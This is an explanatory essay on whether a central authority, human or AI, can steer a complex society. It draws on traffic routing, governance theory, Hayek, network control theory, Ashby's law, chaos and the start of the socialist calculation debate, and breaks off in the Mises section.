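# Ruling and governing complex societies: whether a central authority, human or artificial, can steer them

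## What is the difference between ruling a society and governing it?

Ruling and governing are two ways of directing a society from a centre. A ruler gives each member specific commands, while a governor sets the general rules, incentives and information under which members make their own choices. The centre may be a person, an organisation such as a state or a company, or an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and it counts as a central authority if it claims the right to make the final decision. Economists, political scientists and engineers have argued for about a century over how far such an authority can bring a large society to a goal the authority has chosen. AI adds to the argument because an AI might do the centre's work, and because AI agents (programs that act on their own towards a goal) have begun to interact in large numbers.

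City traffic shows the difference on a small scale. In a city with a million drivers, a ruler collects every driver's destination and sends back a route that the driver must follow. A governor sets the toll for each road and decides how the signals run, and the drivers choose their own routes. A radio station that broadcasts a traffic forecast neither rules nor governs, though some listeners will change their plans.

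A textbook case with two roads puts numbers on this. Suppose that 1,000 of the drivers travel each morning from the same suburb to the same business district. The ring road always takes 60 minutes. The bridge takes 6 minutes for every hundred cars on it, so 30 minutes with 500 cars and 60 minutes with all 1,000. Left alone, drivers keep switching to the bridge for as long as it is quicker, and they stop only when all of them are on it and everybody needs an hour. A ruler who sends 500 each way brings the average down to 45 minutes, which is the best possible result here. A governor can reach the same split with a toll on the bridge that drivers value at half an hour. With 400 cars the bridge then costs a driver 24 minutes plus the toll, which still beats the ring road, so more drivers come. With 600 cars it costs 36 minutes plus the toll, and some leave. The traffic settles at 500. (The drivers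 are no better off than before unless the city hands the toll money back, since each of them bears either an hour's drive or half an hour's drive and a toll worth the other half.)

The forecast does worst. If the radio predicts a 30-minute trip over the bridge, everyone takes the bridge and the forecast turns out false. Only a forecast of 60 minutes would prove correct, and it would leave the traffic as it was.

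Research on traffic broadly supports this, with complications. *GNN-Guided Network Reduction for Centralized Urban Traffic Routing* (Antonov, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) reviews work finding that drivers who choose their own routes generally produce a worse overall result than a central planner would, and that the gap tends to be widest at intermediate levels of traffic. *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* (2022) proves that "market-clearing" tolls, which match the traffic on each road to its capacity, lead drivers by their own choices to the planner's lowest-cost result. So in theory governing, here through tolls, can do everything that ruling does, at least for this kind of goal.

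The effect of giving drivers information is harder to judge. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) cites studies in which knowledge of routes and congestion markedly changes where traffic settles, including some in which drivers with incomplete information end up better off than drivers with more. Navigation apps add a further complication because they update their advice as traffic changes, and, as *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (2026) stresses, the advice changes traffic about as fast. The apps are therefore always forecasting traffic that their own forecasts affect.

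To *rule* is to give agents specific commands about what each must do. To *govern* is to set the general rules, incentives and information under which agents make their own choices. Ruling and governing are methods, whereas steering and influencing are results. To *steer* a society is to bring it as a whole to a chosen goal and keep it there, by either method. To *influence* it is to change what its members are likely to do without being able to determine the outcome. A governor whose toll brings the bridge to 500 cars and keeps it there is steering the traffic. A governor who guesses at the toll is influencing it, and so is a ruler whose orders half the drivers ignore.

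These methods differ by degree. A traffic forecast leaves drivers free to choose, a recommended route puts a little pressure on them, and a toll puts on more. A toll that nobody can afford is effectively a command. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* reports the related complaint that tolls fall hardest on poorer drivers. A toll that works as an incentive for some people can be a prohibition for those who can't afford it.

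Both methods are also hard to carry out. The governor of the bridge has to know what half an hour is worth to the drivers, to avoid a toll so low that the bridge clogs or so high that it stands half empty. The ruler can do without that number but needs to know every destination, and needs 500 people to accept a drive twice as long as their neighbours'. The ruler also has to compute the routes. Antonov and colleagues worked on the road networks of London, New York, Sydney and a district of Prague, and allowed ten seconds to compute routes for all vehicles at once. Calculating over a full network takes too long for that deadline, so they trained a neural network to pick out the stretches of road that matter for each group of vehicles, and an ordinary optimiser then chose routes on that smaller map. In every city the method came closer than its rivals to the answer that the optimiser reached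 on the full map in thirty seconds. A real city would be harder than these tests, which ran in simulation and had the planner solve each batch of trips separately, with road costs that did not update as conditions changed.

Cities mix these methods. A speed limit is a general rule, a congestion charge is an incentive, and a police officer who waves cars away from an accident is giving commands. Some researchers study the mixture. *Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities* (2026) sorts traffic measures into pricing, information and routing. The routing group includes "Stackelberg" schemes, in which a planner directs some of the vehicles and lets the others respond. One person may also both rule and govern. Lansberg (2009), in *Ruling vs. Governing; On the dialects of governance*, describes the head of a pharmaceutical company whose family has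 built an independent board, a family council and a shareholder assembly, which have enabled it to make choices that sometimes challenge his wishes. He remains the undisputed leader, but he sees that each arbitrary use of his influence keeps the family dependent on him, and he asks when he should rule and when he should govern.

### From steering to governance

Political scientists found the same distinction when they studied the post-war state. In *Steering*, the German sociologist Renate Mayntz divides an attempt to steer into four elements: a subject that steers, usually a government; its instruments, above all law; a policy goal; and a target group whose behaviour is supposed to change. In the traffic example, these are the city authority, its tolls and signals, shorter journeys, and the drivers. Mayntz calls the attempt "steering" whether or not it reaches the goal. In the stricter sense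 given above, only success counts as steering, so we can ask whether anyone has ever managed it.

The German word, *Steuerung*, entered social science in the 1960s as a translation of the English "control", a term from cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms) and from the systems theory of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Governments then openly aimed to direct their countries' social and economic development, and West Germany, which was rebuilding, went through what Mayntz calls a "planning euphoria". Many reforms missed their goals, and political scientists tried to find out why.

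Policies failed for several reasons, at different points in the four-part model. Planners lacked data about the problem or held a wrong theory of its causes. They chose an unsuitable instrument, or a constitution or budget ruled out the suitable one. In 1973 Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky showed that even a well-designed policy can fail while officials carry it out, and a decade of research on implementation followed. Administrations lacked capacity, and their officials sometimes held convictions that conflicted with the policy. Target groups could also resist. New protest movements, open refusal to comply with the law, and organisations powerful enough to subvert a policy led observers in the 1970s to speak of a crisis of governability.

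That moved attention from the people steering to the people being steered. Mayntz notes that it matters whether a policy is aimed at many small units, such as households or students, or at a few large ones, such as firms and unions. A ministry can negotiate with a few unions but not with every household.

By the 1980s the term "governance" was replacing "steering". Governance usually means that organisations outside the state help to make and carry out public policy, while the state shifts from controlling to mediating. It sets the rules for organisations it does not directly control. Ruling had not disappeared, though, because the state normally keeps the right to ratify the norms that private bodies work out, and to legislate if self-government proves inadequate. Rival groups often compromise because they know this, an effect that political scientists call the "shadow of hierarchy". The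 sociologist Niklas Luhmann denied that politics could act as society's steering centre, but Mayntz and her colleague Fritz Scharpf disputed his view.

Mayntz still concludes that forcefully guiding a process to a defined end becomes an illusion in a world as interdependent as today's. But the failed reforms in her historical survey show only that particular governments overreached, not that no centre could do better. Her criticism of the steering model is perhaps more useful. Steering theorists, she argues, assume that whoever is steering wants to solve public problems, and they overlook politicians whose goal is to keep power. A government that misses its announced goal may therefore still have achieved its real one.

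"Governance" also has a looser use that would confuse the comparison with ruling. *On the Idea of Governance*, an undated note, treats government as an institution and governance as a process, and applies the second term to business firms, the Kyoto climate agreement, and even economies "governed" by supply and demand. Because nobody sets the law of supply and demand, the note distinguishes governance that includes some capacity to deliberate and act collectively from mere causal influence. Only the deliberate kind counts as governing here.

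### Made orders and grown orders

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known explanation of why a state that could issue commands might prefer to set rules. His explanation, in *Kinds of Order in Society* (1964), rests on a distinction between two kinds of order.

Hayek defines an order as an arrangement regular enough that someone who knows part of it can form correct expectations about the rest. Someone can make an order by putting each element in its place, as a general draws up a line of battle. Hayek calls a social order made this way an organisation. An order can also grow when many elements each respond to their own surroundings in a regular way. His social examples are language and markets. Nine years later, Hayek developed the argument in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, where he gave the two kinds Greek names, *taxis* for the made order and *kosmos* for the grown one.

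He uses physical examples to show what a governor can hope to achieve. A chemist can create the conditions in which a crystal forms, but cannot build one by placing its molecules one at a time. Iron filings scattered on paper above a magnet line up in curves whose general shape anyone can predict, but the position of each filing depends on its weight and roughness and on the surface of the paper. Someone who relies on forces like these can produce a far more complex order than anyone could assemble by hand, but can control only its general character.

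Each kind of order needs its own kind of direction. Commands set up an organisation by giving it a purpose and each member a post. Its rules fill in what the commands leave open, and they differ from post to post. A bus company, for example, commands a driver to take the number 12 this morning and has rules for how she handles fares. The highway code is a different type of rule, because it applies to whole classes of people whom its writers could not name, regardless of where they are going. A grown order depends on general rules of this second type. Hayek prefers them in a complex society because the people who follow them can use knowledge that no centre has.

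Two of his qualifications matter for steering a society. A grown order can rest partly or even entirely on rules that somebody designed, so the idea of a governor who deliberately writes the rules is not contradictory. Every complex society also uses both kinds of order, since government and the firms in a market are organisations.

How much Hayek's limit constrains a government depends on its goal. The bridge toll lets the city control how many cars cross, but not whose. In Hayek's terms, the city controls an abstract feature of the order and gives up control over the detail. The city loses nothing it wanted, because it only wanted to bring the number of cars to 500. A government that wants lower inflation or cleaner air is in a similar position. But a government that wants a particular family housed or a particular town to prosper needs the control over detail that it would have to give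 up.

Hayek goes further and claims that isolated commands can never improve a grown order, because they disturb a balance that people have struck using facts the commander doesn't know. The example of the two roads suggests that this is too strong. If the planner orders 300 drivers onto the ring road and leaves the other 700 alone, all 700 take the bridge, in 42 minutes, and the average falls from 60 minutes to about 47. Theoretical work on Stackelberg routing, which *Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities* cites, also finds reductions in congestion, even where drivers comply only with some probability. Hayek could fairly reply that the planner in these models already knows how long every road takes at every level of traffic, while his argument is about commanders who lack such knowledge. Whether his claim holds therefore depends on how much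 the commander knows.

His chapter on the two orders opens with a passage from Adam Smith about the "man of system", who thinks he can arrange the members of a society as a hand arranges chess pieces, and forgets that each member has a principle of motion of their own. This objection is different from the one about ignorance, because even a ruler who knew everything about the current state of a society could find that its members didn't move as he directed.

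### Agents one can program and agents one cannot

Computer scientists who build systems of many interacting programs drew a similar distinction, in the same place as Smith. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016), a doctoral thesis on formal models of institutions, describes three ways of getting autonomous agents to meet a system's goals. In "bottom-up control", the designer programs each agent so that its behaviour fits with that of the others. "Top-down governance" is for agents the designer can't program, because they are human or because strangers wrote them. The designer instead states how agents should behave and attaches rewards and penalties. In the third, which mixes the two, programmers build agents that can read whatever rules they meet and adjust to them.

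Rules can be hard or soft. Under what King calls regimentation, breaking the rule is impossible, as when a barrier keeps everyone without a ticket off the platform. Under enforcement, a passenger can board without a ticket but risks a fine, and the guard can put her off the train if she refuses to pay. Regimentation has two weaknesses. The designer must be able to build the barrier, and the barrier makes no exceptions, even though some are justified, as when a driver rushing someone to hospital ought to be able to break the speed limit.

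A barrier is hard to classify as either ruling or governing. It applies to everyone alike, as a general rule does, but it leaves no choice, as a command backed by force does. Software has many such barriers, which is one reason the difference between ruling and governing blurs more easily among AI agents than among people.

King and Hayek both arrive at general rules, but for different reasons. Hayek argues that a central authority could give orders but would do better not to, because it knows too little. In King's account, the system designer may know exactly what every agent should do but has no way to make them do it.

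### What counts as a society

The traffic on the bridge is a small *complex system*, meaning that its overall behaviour arises from the interaction of its parts and cannot be worked out by examining each part separately. An hour-long queue forms even though no driver wants one. A *multi-agent society* is a complex system made up of a large population of agents, whether people, AI agents or both, who have their own objectives and interact over time under shared rules. Some groups of agents are easy to direct because they are not societies in this sense.

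For the artificial case, *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four properties and gives examples of systems that lack each one.

| Property | What it requires | What lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual objectives | Each agent pursues its own interests, or its user's, even against other agents or the system | A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write code together |
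| Rules and governance | Agents share limits on what they may do and see, and a way to settle disputes | Agents that deal with one another ad hoc across the open internet |
| Autonomy | The agents themselves make the decisions | Trading programs that carry out a fixed strategy |
| Scale and complexity | A large population keeps interacting over time, with patterns that no single agent explains | Three agents haggling over a price |

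The coding team is the most important example for questions of authority. Its three agents do different work, but none has an interest apart from the code, so the team as a whole is the smallest unit that acts independently. Whoever directs it is in effect organising one agent. Members of a society can also share a goal. Traders in a market may all want profit, but they still form a society because each can pursue it at the expense of the others and of the market's owner. A company that reports putting hundreds of AI agents to work on a single project has shown that it can run an organisation, in Hayek's sense of the word.

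By this standard, no AI agent society exists yet, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The closest example they discuss is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It has enough agents and sustained interaction, but its public posts do not show how much the agents decide for themselves and how much their users prompt them. Evidence about governing AI societies therefore comes from partial cases for now and deserves less weight.

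The definition also implies, though its proposers do not say so, that if a ruler commanded every action of every agent, the agents would lose their autonomy and the population would cease to be a society. Hayek likewise thought that a fully organised human society would depend on one mind and would soon be primitive. Actual rulers stop well short of this, and even the driver with an assigned route still chose her destination.

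A centre can steer such a population only if it knows enough to choose well and can get its decisions carried out. Arguments about planning often confuse these two conditions. In Mayntz's list of failed reforms, missing data and mistaken theories are problems of knowledge, while weak administrations and defiant citizens are problems of carrying decisions out. Either kind of problem can occur without the other. A city might work out the perfect split of traffic between the ring road and the bridge, but find that the 500 drivers it sends the long way round refuse to go. Or its drivers might be perfectly obedient but its map wrong. The two problems can also make each other worse, because a driver who expects to lose from the plan has a reason to lie about her destination.

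## What does it take to control a system of many agents?

In control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to steer machines and processes, controlling a system means choosing its inputs so that it follows a desired path or ends in a desired state (Liu and Barabási, 2015, *Control Principles of Complex Networks*). The usual method is feedback, in which a controller measures the gap between the actual and the desired result and adjusts the input to reduce it. James Watt fitted his steam engines with a governor, a set of spinning weights that worked this way. When an engine ran too fast, the weights swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve, which slowed the engine.

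A city could also set the bridge toll by feedback, raising it a little after any morning when more than 500 cars crossed and lowering it a little after a quieter one. The city would only need to know that a higher toll deters some drivers, not what half an hour is worth to them. But this toll holds just one number steady, and a ruler who wants to put many people in many different positions has a harder problem.

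### Kalman's test

Control theorists describe a system by its *state*, a list of numbers containing everything about its present condition that affects its future. The *inputs* are the quantities a controller can set, and the *outputs* are those it can measure. A system is *controllable* if some choice of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is *observable* if someone can work out its starting state by watching the outputs for a while.

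A system can have more state variables than inputs and still be controllable. A car on a straight road has two state variables, its position and its speed. The driver controls both through one input, the forward or backward force she applies using the pedals. She can bring the car to any point at any speed because she can vary that force over time.

Timing does not always help. Suppose an announcer addresses two listeners, and every announcement moves the first listener's opinion exactly twice as far as the second's. If both start at zero, the announcer can bring them to 2 and 1, or to 10 and 5, but never to 3 and 3.

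In 1963 the engineer Rudolf Kalman published a general test for whether a system is controllable. To apply it, one lists the directions in which the inputs push the state directly, then the directions in which those pushes travel after one round of influence between the parts, after two rounds, and so on. The system is controllable exactly when the list contains N independent directions, where N is the number of variables that describe the state. In matrix notation, [B, AB, A²B, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B] must have rank N, where A records how strongly each part influences the others and B records where the inputs enter. The test applies to linear systems, in which doubling a push doubles its effect, and it assumes that A and B never change.

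If we list the announcer first and then the two listeners, the input pushes the state in the direction (1, 0, 0). One round later the push reaches the listeners as (0, 2, 1), and it stops there because the listeners influence nobody. The state has three numbers but the input produces only two independent directions, so the system fails the test. A private message to the first listener adds a third independent direction, (0, 1, 0), and the system passes.

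The same network is hard to observe. A centre that measured only the announcer would learn nothing about the listeners, because they don't influence the announcer. But in a chain of three people, where each influences only the next, a centre can bring all three to chosen values by sending a signal to the first, and can work out the state of all three from measurements of the last.

### How many people need a signal of their own?

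Kalman's test becomes unusable for large networks because it requires the strength of every influence and rounding errors make the calculation unreliable. Using trial and error to find the smallest set of people to address would also take about 10³⁰ tests in a network of 100. In 1974, C.-T. Lin removed the need to know the strengths by introducing the idea of structural controllability. Knowing only who influences whom is enough to work out whether a network is controllable for almost all possible strengths.

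Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási removed the second difficulty in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011). Applied to a society, their method starts with an arrow from each person to everyone that person influences. A maximum matching is the largest possible set of these arrows in which no two start at the same person and no two end at the same person. Anyone without a matching arrow pointing at them is a driver node and needs a separate signal from outside. With N people and M arrows in the matching, there are N − M drivers, or 1 if N − M is zero. A computer can find the matching quickly even for a million people.

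Suppose one centre broadcasts a single signal to ten subjects, forming a network of 11 nodes. All ten arrows start at the centre, so the matching can contain only one of them. That leaves 11 − 1 = 10 drivers, the centre and nine of the subjects. By broadcasting alone, the centre controls two of the eleven dimensions, which are its own state and the one fixed pattern in which the subjects all move together.

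An organisation chart does only a little better. If a head has three deputies and each deputy has three clerks, four of the 13 people have subordinates. Each of those four can contribute one arrow to the matching, so nine people still need their own signal. Liu and Barabási describe the obstacle as a small set of nodes trying to rule a larger one. The smallest case is two subordinates who share a superior.

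Influence among the subjects can remove the obstacle. If the first of the ten subjects also influences the second, the second the third, and so on down to the tenth, the matching contains ten arrows and the centre is the only driver. In theory, gossip can make a population easier to control, because each subject reacts to a different mixture of signals. This fits what Liu, Slotine and Barabási found in real networks. Sparse networks with a few highly connected hubs need the most drivers, and dense networks with evenly spread connections need few. About 80% of the nodes in gene regulation networks were drivers, while a few social networks had the smallest shares of all those studied.

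This comparison assumes that people tell all their acquaintances the same thing, because the model gives each node one state that affects all its neighbours. In fact people tell different things to different acquaintances, and *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) treats networks in which they do. Liu and Barabási report that the ranking then reverses, so that uneven networks need fewer drivers than even ones, and hubs make the best drivers. A centre that can tell each of its ten subjects something different is the only driver its network needs, although it now has to send ten signals.

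### Subjects with dynamics of their own

In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) challenged another assumption behind the original count, that a node stays in the same state forever if nothing influences it. Most real components drift back to a resting state on their own. Molecules decay, for example, and neurons return to baseline activity.

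Mathematically, such a drift is an arrow from a node to itself. In the broadcasting example, these arrows form a complete matching of the eleven nodes, so the number of drivers falls from ten to one. Any other network whose nodes all drift also needs only one driver. The one signal must still enter at enough points to reach every node, directly or through others.

An announcer can move two people's opinions separately even when both hear the same broadcasts. Suppose two listeners react equally strongly, but from one day to the next the first keeps 90% of any change in opinion and the second only 10%. Both start at zero, and on Monday the announcer pushes them up by 10 points. By Tuesday the first is at 9 and the second at 1. The announcer then pushes both down by 1 point, which leaves the first at 8 and the second back at zero.

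The trick works only if the listeners forget at different rates. If both kept 90%, no sequence of announcements could separate them. Liu and Barabási show that a network whose members all drift identically needs as many drivers as one with no drift. The network of one centre and ten subjects would need ten drivers if all the subjects forgot at the same rate, five if they fell into two equal groups with different rates, and one if all ten rates differed.

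Cowan and colleagues argue that controllability is the wrong thing to ask about, because nearly every system is controllable in theory. To support this, they point to the conclusion that one signal could run a power grid or a food web, which they call "neither reasonable nor practical". They would rather ask whether a system is *almost* uncontrollable, so that moving it takes enormous inputs.

They also point out that reaching a state differs from staying there. The two listeners stand at 8 and 0 on Tuesday, but by Wednesday the first has slipped to about 7. To hold several quantities at chosen values, a controller needs at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities. This matters for steering in the sense used here, which includes keeping a society at its goal. One toll can hold the number of cars on one bridge, and a city that also wants to fix the number of lorries needs a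 second toll. (The economist Jan Tinbergen gave governments a similar rule: they need at least as many independent instruments as they have targets.)

### How much effort control takes

The two listeners also show what "almost uncontrollable" means. If the first still keeps 90% of a change overnight but the second keeps 89%, the announcer must push by 800 points on Monday and by −712 on Tuesday to leave the first at 8 and the second at zero. Control theorists usually measure effort by the sum of the squared inputs, which they call "control energy" even when it has nothing to do with physical energy. The same result now takes more than 11,000 times as much control energy as it did when the listeners differed widely.

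*Controlling complex networks* (2012) derived the first general bounds on the effort needed for control, and later work extended them. In the models that Liu and Barabási review, the worst-case effort grows more slowly than the network if the controller drives every node. With only one driver, it grows like eᴺ, where N is the number of nodes, so ten extra nodes multiply it by about 22,000. With several drivers, it grows like e raised to the number of nodes per driver. A centre that drives one node in ten can therefore keep the exponent at about ten, but only if it adds drivers as fast as the network grows. Allowing more time also reduces the effort, but only up to a point.

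*The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) describes the conflict between the two lines of research. The networks that need the fewest drivers in theory may need unrealistic amounts of energy in practice. The paper proposes a fairly small remedy, adding a few signals at well-chosen nodes.

Another remedy is to set fewer targets. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016) shows that fixing the state of only some nodes, with the same number of signals, takes far less energy. According to *Energy Scaling with Control Distance in Complex Networks* (2018), the expected energy rises exponentially with the number of nodes whose final state the controller prescribes, and it also depends on how far those nodes are from the driven ones. This is a rough numerical counterpart to Hayek's remark about crystals and iron filings. A city has one target if it wants 500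 cars on the bridge, but a thousand if it wants particular people there.

Even small changes can take a lot of effort. Liu and Barabási report that Jie Sun and Adilson Motter (2013) studied linear systems with fewer inputs than state variables. They found that from almost any starting point, the route to some neighbouring state that takes the least effort goes far away before coming back. Sun and Motter also found that numerical attempts at control always failed when the number of inputs was below a threshold, even in networks that pass Kalman's test. A ruler who understood such a network perfectly might still have to cause its members large upheavals to make a slight change.

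### Ashby's law

Network theory assumes that nothing from outside disturbs the system while the controller works. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, asked how many different responses a regulator needs to keep a system steady despite such disturbances. He summed up his answer, the law of requisite variety, as "only variety can destroy variety" (quoted by the Cybernetics Society), where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities.

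The law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response is the same. Suppose that 1,000 different emergencies can hit a city and that the city has ten emergency plans. However the city assigns its plans, at least one of them has to cover at least 100 emergencies. Those emergencies lead to at least 100 different outcomes, since the response to each is the same. The city would need at least 1,000 plans to guarantee a single outcome.

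Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the rule as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, with variety measured on a logarithmic scale. V(E) is the variety of the outcomes, V(D) that of the disturbances and V(R) that of the responses. K is buffering, the variety that the system absorbs without responding, as a thick wall evens out the temperature of a room. Because of K, the popular version of the law, that a controller must have at least as much variety as its surroundings, is false in general. For example, a bacterium copes with a complicated environment using two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, which are usually enough to reach food and escape poison.

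Ashby's law applies fully only where each problem needs its own solution. This condition can fail in human affairs too, which helps whoever is in charge. For example, evacuating a building works for a gas leak, a fire and a bomb threat, with much the same outcome each time.

A ruler with too few responses can also reduce the variety of the subjects. If every farm grows the same crop and every shop keeps the same hours, fewer different things can go wrong, and one order fits everyone. States have often simplified societies for a related reason, to make them easier to understand from the centre. But the subjects lose whatever benefits their variety gave them. The barriers that King calls regimentation also reduce variety, by removing options so that nobody has to respond to them.

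A governor can let the members of a society handle most disturbances themselves. When a water main bursts, thousands of drivers find their own way round it, and the traffic department needs no plan for that street. The drivers supply the variety of responses needed to deal with the disturbance. General rules, such as the one that drivers must pull over for an ambulance, draw on that variety without requiring the centre to foresee each case.

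A ruler with ten plans can choose only among those ten, however intelligent the ruler is. An AI that could write a separate instruction for every driver would have far more responses available than a ministry that sends out circulars. To use them, it would also have to tell the drivers' situations apart, because a controller cannot match a response to a difference it does not detect.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

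Ashby later made a more ambitious claim with Roger Conant in their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Taken literally, the title would mean that nobody can govern a society well without a model of it.

Their theorem deals with a regulator that sees the state of a system and picks a response, which together with the state determines the outcome. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which in information theory means minimising the entropy of the outcomes. They prove that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. If a regulator varies its response to a state and the outcomes differ, settling on one of the responses would make the overall result more predictable. If the outcomes are the same, varying the response achieves nothing, and a regulator that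 doesn't vary it is simpler. Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule, which assigns one response to each state, a model.

That is much less than the title suggests. In his book, Ashby had described a much stricter likeness between machines, called isomorphism. Two machines are isomorphic if a one-to-one relabelling of their states and inputs turns a description of the first into a description of the second. His example is a heavy wheel on a spring and an electrical circuit with suitably adjusted parts. The two give identical readings for every sequence of inputs, so an engineer can learn how the wheel will behave by experimenting on the circuit.

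A rule that assigns responses to states doesn't allow such experiments. If one response is best in every state, the rule can assign it to all of them, and a regulator that never varies its behaviour then counts as a model of the system. The theorem also assumes that the regulator has access to the true state, so it leaves out regulators that have to infer the state from partial data, which are the ones that would gain most from a model. A "good" regulator here is one that keeps outcomes predictable, even if they are undesirable, such as a house that is always at freezing point.

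So the theorem does not show that a centre needs a theory of its society. The city that adjusts its toll after each morning's traffic follows a simple rule, without any theory of its drivers. Such a rule works as long as mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. A city deciding whether to build a second bridge needs a prediction, because it will learn the effect on traffic only after it has spent the money.

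### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Some systems defeat prediction even when their equations are known exactly. A system is chaotic if small differences in its state grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. An error of size δ in today's measurement becomes δeᵏᵗ after a time t if k is the rate of growth. Physicists write this rate as λ and call it the Lyapunov exponent. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size, Δ, that the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

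T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends it by ln 1,000/λ ≈ 6.9/λ, and measuring a million times more precisely extends it by about 13.8/λ.

In a textbook model of an insect population, for example, if x is this year's population as a fraction of the most that the habitat can hold, next year's is 3.9 × x × (1 − x). The population varies chaotically, with λ at roughly 0.5 per year. If a biologist measures x to within 0.001 and can tolerate an error of 0.1, the forecast lasts about nine years. A measurement a thousand times more precise extends it to about 23 years.

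Weather forecasters face the same difficulty. Simulations of the atmosphere have become steadily better at short-range forecasts, but beyond about ten days they do worse than a guess from historical averages. Some writers on AI argue from such cases that even a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would not be omniscient. Better instruments and more computing power reduce δ, the error in the initial measurements, but quantum uncertainty stops it from reaching zero, and the precision needed grows exponentially with the length of the forecast.

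Averages often remain predictable when particular events do not. Historical climate averages, for example, are still a usable guide to the weather on dates too far ahead to forecast. This is of some help to a governor who cares about totals. But some chaotic systems can settle into quite different patterns depending on tiny differences at the start, and in others the averages themselves drift unpredictably.

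But a controller need not predict far ahead. An expert pinball player can't say where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it where the flippers can reach it. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke turned this idea into a method for controlling chaotic systems in 1990. The insect population has an equilibrium at x ≈ 0.744, where it would stay if it got there exactly. The equilibrium is unstable, because a small deviation nearly doubles each year and changes sign. But the population comes close to it sooner or later, and then a keeper can step in. If the population is 0.001 too high, it would be 0.0019 too low the next year. Raising the growth factor from 3.9 to 3.91 for one year, perhaps with a little extra food, cancels the error. The keeper needs to predict only one year ahead, and repeats the correction whenever necessary.

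Chaos even helps here, because the system magnifies small corrections as well as small errors. But small corrections can hold the population at 0.744 only because that is already an equilibrium of the equations. To hold it at 0.5, the keeper would have to cut the growth factor by nearly half, to 2, and keep it there. A centre that relies on small corrections can therefore choose only among conditions that the society could almost maintain by itself.

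The corrections also have to arrive in time. The gap between them can be no longer than the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the controller can predict. If errors in some part of an economy outgrow the tolerable size in a month, a ministry that needs three months to collect figures and issue orders will always be correcting a situation that no longer exists. An AI that did the same work in an hour could succeed even if it could predict no further ahead than the ministry. Speed helps more than precision because the horizon grows only with the logarithm of precision.

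It is uncertain how far this applies to societies. Researchers have no agreed equations from which to calculate λ for a society, and some parts of social life, such as the number of pupils who will start school next year, are easy to predict. A small disturbance that would grow in the atmosphere may also die out in a society because the people it affects act to correct it.

### What intelligence cannot change

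Several of these limits apply to every controller, however intelligent, in any system that meets their conditions. A controller with ten responses can't cancel 1,000 disturbances that each need a different response. It can't move two people apart with signals to which both react identically, hold two independent quantities steady with one input, or forecast a chaotic system far beyond its prediction horizon. It can get around these limits only by changing the conditions, through new signals, finer responses or faster measurements. An AI might well find these, but it would need access to the society as well as intelligence, because somebody must install the sensors and the members must receive the messages.

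The counts of driver nodes and the laws of control energy are weaker evidence, since they describe linear systems whose parts always react in the same way. They can make control look harder than it is. Liu and Barabási give the example of a car, whose linear equations imply that it can never move sideways, although drivers parallel park by combining steering with driving back and forth. They write that a general theory of controllability for nonlinear systems may not be feasible. Governments also do not need full controllability. A society may have millions of conceivable states that no central authority could bring about, but this matters only if the authority wants one of them.

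The same equations can also make controlling people look easier than it is. The announcer who pushed by 10 points on Monday and took back 1 on Tuesday relied on listeners continuing to react at the same rates. After a few weeks, the listeners may notice that Monday's announcements are exaggerated and begin to discount them. The announcer's calculation would still be correct for the listeners of the first week, but better arithmetic would not make it correct for the listeners now, because the matrix A would have changed in response to the announcer.

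All of these calculations also assume that the controller already knows the system's equations. Liu and Barabási write that a controller would need an accurate map of who or what influences whom, a description of how each part behaves, and the values of the parameters. For most complex systems, at least one of these is missing. When they wrote, the available maps of protein interactions in human cells covered less than 20% of the possible pairs, despite years of laboratory work on molecules, which, unlike people, cannot deliberately hide their interactions.

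## What knowledge did central planners lack?

A government that runs a whole economy from the centre needs to know who supplies whom and how each factory and farm works, and it needs figures for all of it. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether any government could know all this. Their argument, called the socialist calculation debate, began just after several European states had directed their economies during the First World War, and while the Bolsheviks were trying to do without markets in Russia.

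### Mises and the missing prices

Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist, opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He imagined a state that owns all the means of production and gives people coupons for beer, tobacco and clothes. People swap the coupons, so consumer goods acquire exchange rates. If one cigar trades for five cigarettes, the state learns something about what smokers want. But steel, land and locomotives have no prices, because the state owns them all and nobody buys or sells them.

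Without prices, a state would have trouble deciding whether to build a new railway. The line would make some transport cheaper, but building it would use steel, coal, machines and labour that could be used elsewhere. A private company can compare the savings and the costs in money. The state has only quantities such as tonnes and hours, which have no common unit. It could still order the railway, but Mises thought the decision would rest on vague estimates. He granted that the state might know exactly which goods people need most urgently, but argued that it could not work out the cheapest way to make them.

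Mises argued that the state's coal industry could not set a real price by charging the state's iron industry for coal, because real prices form only when each side owns what it trades. He knew that many state-owned firms of his time kept sensible accounts, but he thought they managed this because they could use the prices of the private firms around them. He also conceded that an economy in which nothing ever changed could manage without calculation.

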